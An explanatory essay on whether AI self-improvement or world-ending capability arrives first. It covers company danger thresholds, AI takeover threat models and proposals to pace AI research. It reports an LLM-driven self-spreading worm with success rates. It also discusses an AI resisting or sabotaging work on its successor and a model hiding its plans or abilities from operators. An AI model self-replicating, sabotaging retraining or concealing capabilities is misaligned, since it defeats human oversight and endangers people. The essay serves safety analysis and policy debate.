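Two papers are a very small sample, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. Clark, one of Anthropic's co-founders, still regards creativity as a major unknown in predicting when AI could run its own development. If most progress comes from scaling things up and fixing what breaks, AI that lacks creativity might still make rapid gains, even if it couldn't fully automate its development.

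### World-ending capability first

If a shortage of computing power for experiments kept the research loop from sustaining itself, AI would still improve at its usual pace as companies bought more chips, and those chips would run more copies of it. Karnofsky's argument requires only very large numbers of AIs with roughly human ability, and Sable defeats humanity before it can redesign itself. AI could therefore become able to end the world without its progress speeding up.

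Some dangerous abilities take surprisingly little intelligence. Clark also reports on a prototype computer worm that runs a freely available 2025 language model on the machines it infects and uses it to plan attacks on others. In tests, the worm found weaknesses about 80 percent of the time, exploited them about 53 percent of the time, and then copied itself in 88 percent of cases, for an overall success rate of about 37 percent.

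At that rate, a copy that attacks three machines produces 1.1 new copies on average. Because *k* is again above 1, the worm would spread until it ran short of vulnerable machines or people removed copies faster than it made them. The researchers had given the model ready-made tools for breaking in and copying itself. A worm like this could not defeat humanity, so the result suggests that an AI could spread beyond anyone's control long before it could destroy the world, contrary to Leake's guess that the two would come close together.

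An AI might also choose not to improve itself. Yudkowsky thought that even a digital von Neumann might hesitate for fear of damaging his goals. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib similarly argues that an AI that can't make a smarter successor share its goals has the same reason to fear that successor as people have to fear AI. It might therefore seek power with the abilities it already has.

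An AI's reluctance to help build its successor would delay rapid gains only if it could stop the research. Companies decide when to train a new model, and they don't need the current model's consent. A reluctant AI would have to persuade them to stop or sabotage the work without being caught. If it expected to be replaced anyway, it might prefer to take part and influence what came next. It would also have less to fear if AIs became good at aligning their successors, which developers want them to learn.

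This order also becomes less likely the harder it is to defeat humanity. If Kraus and Collier are right that intelligence alone is far from enough to gain power, AI improving at its usual pace might need many years to be able to do so. That would give AI research more time to become self-sustaining.

### Both at nearly the same time

According to *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, software accounted for about half of AI progress over the previous five years. The talk suggests that once AI could fully automate AI research, software progress could become perhaps ten times faster. The need to retrain models, the need for expensive experiments and the growing difficulty of finding improvements might all slow it down, but the talk treats none of these as decisive. This acceleration might come just as AI was acquiring extremely dangerous new abilities.

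One reason to expect this is that very different abilities have improved together. In July 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as a general-purpose model that was not specifically trained for cyber tasks, and attributed any skill it had at them mainly to general progress.

Robotics is another example. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not make a four-legged robot perform a set of tasks, and people working with the model took 181 minutes to complete them. According to Clark, Opus 4.7 completed all but one by itself in under ten minutes in May 2026. Anthropic says it had made no concerted effort to improve its models' robotics skills. If general training improves research, hacking and the control of machines together, an AI that reaches one threshold is likely to be fairly close to the other.

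Some forecasts also point to the same period. Mowshowitz thinks full recursive self-improvement is possible in 2027. In September Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's agents, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. But he was describing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far from the end of humanity. Defeating humanity might also require factories and robots, which take longer to build than a better model takes to train.

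### Illustration 2: how long the gap lasts

Thresholds that are far apart in capability can still be close together in time. Suppose one threshold is at 10 units of capability and the other is at 16. If capability rises by one unit a month, AI would cross them six months apart. If gains are rapid and capability rises by ten units a month, it would cross them about 18 days apart.

| Order | Threshold at 10 | Threshold at 16 | Gap |
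|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid gains, then world-ending capability | After 10 months | After 10.6 months | 18 days |
| World-ending capability, then rapid gains | After 10 months | After 16 months | 6 months |

The 18-day gap would leave governments almost no time to respond to the first clear sign of acceleration. If the pace only doubled, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic, the gap would last three months.

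A six-month gap isn't necessarily safer. It would begin with AI already able to end the world, and humanity would survive only if no AI used that ability, either on its own or at someone's direction. But people could study a dangerous system while it improved at a familiar pace, and they might still be able to restrict it. World-ending capability arrives only 18 days apart in the two cases, so most of the time to prepare comes before either threshold.

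### Before full generality

Either event could happen while AI still lacked some ordinary human abilities. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, expect growth spurts in narrow areas. But rapid gains that continue for years would probably either require broad ability or produce it.

An AI needs even less generality to end the world if people supply what it lacks, as in the earlier example of a program that can design viruses but do nothing else. If people misuse AI, world-ending capability could therefore come well before full generality. A takeover by AI alone probably requires much broader ability, because the AI would need skills in so many fields that a serious weakness in any of them might ruin its plan.

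If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that general intelligence is not a single capacity, it has no definite place in the order. We could still ask whether AI acquired a particular skill, such as lasting memory, before either of the other events.

### The danger thresholds that companies have set

AI companies test new models against thresholds meant to show when stronger safeguards are needed. Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons has two levels. A model reaches CB-1 if it could help people make known weapons. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a model reaches CB-2 if it could replace the extremely specialized expertise that a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy a novel weapon.

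| Danger | Anthropic's position by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) | Treats its leading models as having reached it |
| Cyberattack | Restricted Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability |
| AI research (progress dramatically accelerated by AI) | Not reached, though it "may imminently" be |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2) | Not reached |

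CB-2 has become harder to rule out. In June, Anthropic called its decision on Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of a later exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports made with Opus 5.5. But none scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated the originality of minor variations on existing work. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached CB-2, but wanted Anthropic to explain what result would have changed its decision.

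Anthropic's system cards report hacking ability separately from the biological and AI research thresholds. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that people could use Fable 5 without safeguards to cause serious damage. Anthropic therefore released Fable 5 with filters that send some requests to a weaker model. It gave Mythos 5, which lacks some of those filters, to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems.

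The threshold for AI research is the most disputed. Cotra explains that overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and automation by AI must be a plausible cause. She thinks Anthropic has already met both conditions.

Anthropic decided in November that Mythos 5.2 had not reached this threshold, and Mowshowitz objected. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

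Other companies issued their warnings in different orders. OpenAI first treated a model as highly capable in biology and chemistry in July 2025 (ChatGPT agent), and in cybersecurity in February 2026 (GPT-5.3-Codex). At that time it had not judged any model highly capable of AI self-improvement. At Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an early warning for cyberattacks in spring 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off one for chemical and biological weapons that August. Google's early warnings mean that a model is approaching a dangerous level, so they aren't equivalent to OpenAI's classifications.

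These records are weak evidence about whether rapid gains will come before world-ending capability, because companies choose how much ability each threshold requires. On the scale in the first illustration, a company could set its biological threshold at 5 and its AI research threshold at 9. Its models would then reach the biological threshold first, even if rapid gains began at 10 and world-ending capability at 13. Anthropic's research threshold seems to fall between its two biological ones, so the order depends on which biological threshold we compare it with.

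The thresholds also change, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists revisions to those for both AI research and novel weapons. Tests can lag behind too. MCNAIR points out that Anthropic's decision on novel weapons depends heavily on evaluations that people have to run, and that the newest automated test it knew of dated from May.

Risk ratings can change for reasons other than ability. In September Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after its models' behavior in cybersecurity tests. None of the thresholds here directly measures whether millions of AIs, with the machines and authority people have given them, could defeat humanity.

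### Whether speed changes the outcome

In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the speed of takeoff affects how urgently people must act but not the outcome. If companies keep improving AI until it surpasses humans, they expect everyone to die, whether this takes weeks or decades. They compare waiting until the danger is obvious to seeing our ancestors' first fires and asking to be woken when someone is halfway to the moon. Reaching that point took millions of years, and the rest of the trip took two days.

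Steady growth would not necessarily give much warning either. Yudkowsky and Soares describe bacteria that double every hour. They take a day or two to become visible in a dish, but only a few more hours to cover it.

They mean that a slower takeoff won't save people who use the extra time to keep building. Time could still be valuable, since there would be no reason to act soon if action couldn't change the outcome. The disagreement is over what else people could do with the time.

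In his September essay, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two, if spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk from AI. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when studying models to prevent such dangers was like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have something useful to study. Kokotajlo similarly says in Axios' *First look* that delay gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence raises.

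Suppose companies will build superintelligence in one year, and a slowdown would add two more. The slowdown saves everyone if researchers need two years to learn how to make it safe, but only postpones the disaster if they need ten. Speed therefore affects the outcome if the necessary work fits into the time gained, and nobody can yet show that it will. Amodei is more hopeful about this than Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small.

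The order also affects how useful the time for safety work is. If rapid gains come first, most of that work has to happen before they begin, on models much weaker than the ones it is meant to control. If world-ending capability comes first, researchers may have longer to study a dangerous model, but the model may be hiding what it can do.

Yudkowsky described such a case in his 2021 exchange with Tallinn. An AI might plot openly while still too naive to hide its plans, and when the plots disappeared, its operators might conclude that they had fixed the problem. He also doubted that a disaster would lead to an effective response. Covid-19 had killed about 600,000 Americans by then, and he thought their institutions had changed very little.

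### Slowing AI-run research

In July 2026 about 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Clark reprints. They warned that automated research might accelerate AI beyond human understanding or control, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing it. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They were concerned that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the means of slowing down together don't exist. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, lists Amodei and several of Anthropic's co-founders among the signers.

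In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing legislation based on risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and a wider effort to pace AI development. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei would also block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. He still opposes a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

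The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. Like delayed neutrons in a reactor, the wait would make each round take longer without reducing the improvement it yields, so a self-sustaining loop would still grow. In the growth example where *a* − *b* is 0.2, the tenth doubling of efficiency takes only five weeks. If every doubling needed a new model and every new model had to wait 90 days, each doubling would take at least that long.

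Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day wait. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of each measure. He assumed the longer waiting period began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, however small.

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities: 2 to 3 days |
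| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks; nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months; nearly all white-collar work: 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only about two to three days (5 to 7 percent of the delay), because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, and all the estimates are very uncertain.

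StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That could be accurate for the race, since Anthropic might lose much of its lead in six weeks, but the delay might barely change when AI becomes dangerous.

A waiting period works best if rapid gains come first. If world-ending capability comes first, a company could keep a new model out of AI research for 90 days and still let it hack, design viruses or run factories. Amodei's proposal to block dangerous models would cover that case if evaluators could recognize them.

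Lifland supports giving governments this power but expects disputes over how to use it, because the science of risk assessment is immature. He would rather limit the computing power companies can use for AI research. This would slow the loop without anyone having to judge how dangerous each model is, though it would do less about a model that is already dangerous.

Other critics question Amodei's role. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A rule proposed by the leading company can still be sound, but its position is a good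 reason for someone else to set the limits and check that companies obey them.

Rules within one country may not provide enough time. The passage that StanislavKrym quotes puts American companies' lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most, with rare exceptions. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. Axios reports that the AI Futures Project's July plan would use a verified agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040, with AI companies sharing almost everything except their models' weights.

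Researchers at MIRI want a halt until AI development can continue without catastrophic risk. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a group of countries in capping the size of training runs and banning or limiting dangerous research, while people keep using today's safe applications. Restricting training would slow both the research loop and the growth of dangerous abilities, so it could help whichever threshold came first. But existing models could still become more dangerous as people gave them more robots and authority, and the agreement would work only if two governments that distrust each other could verify each other's compliance.
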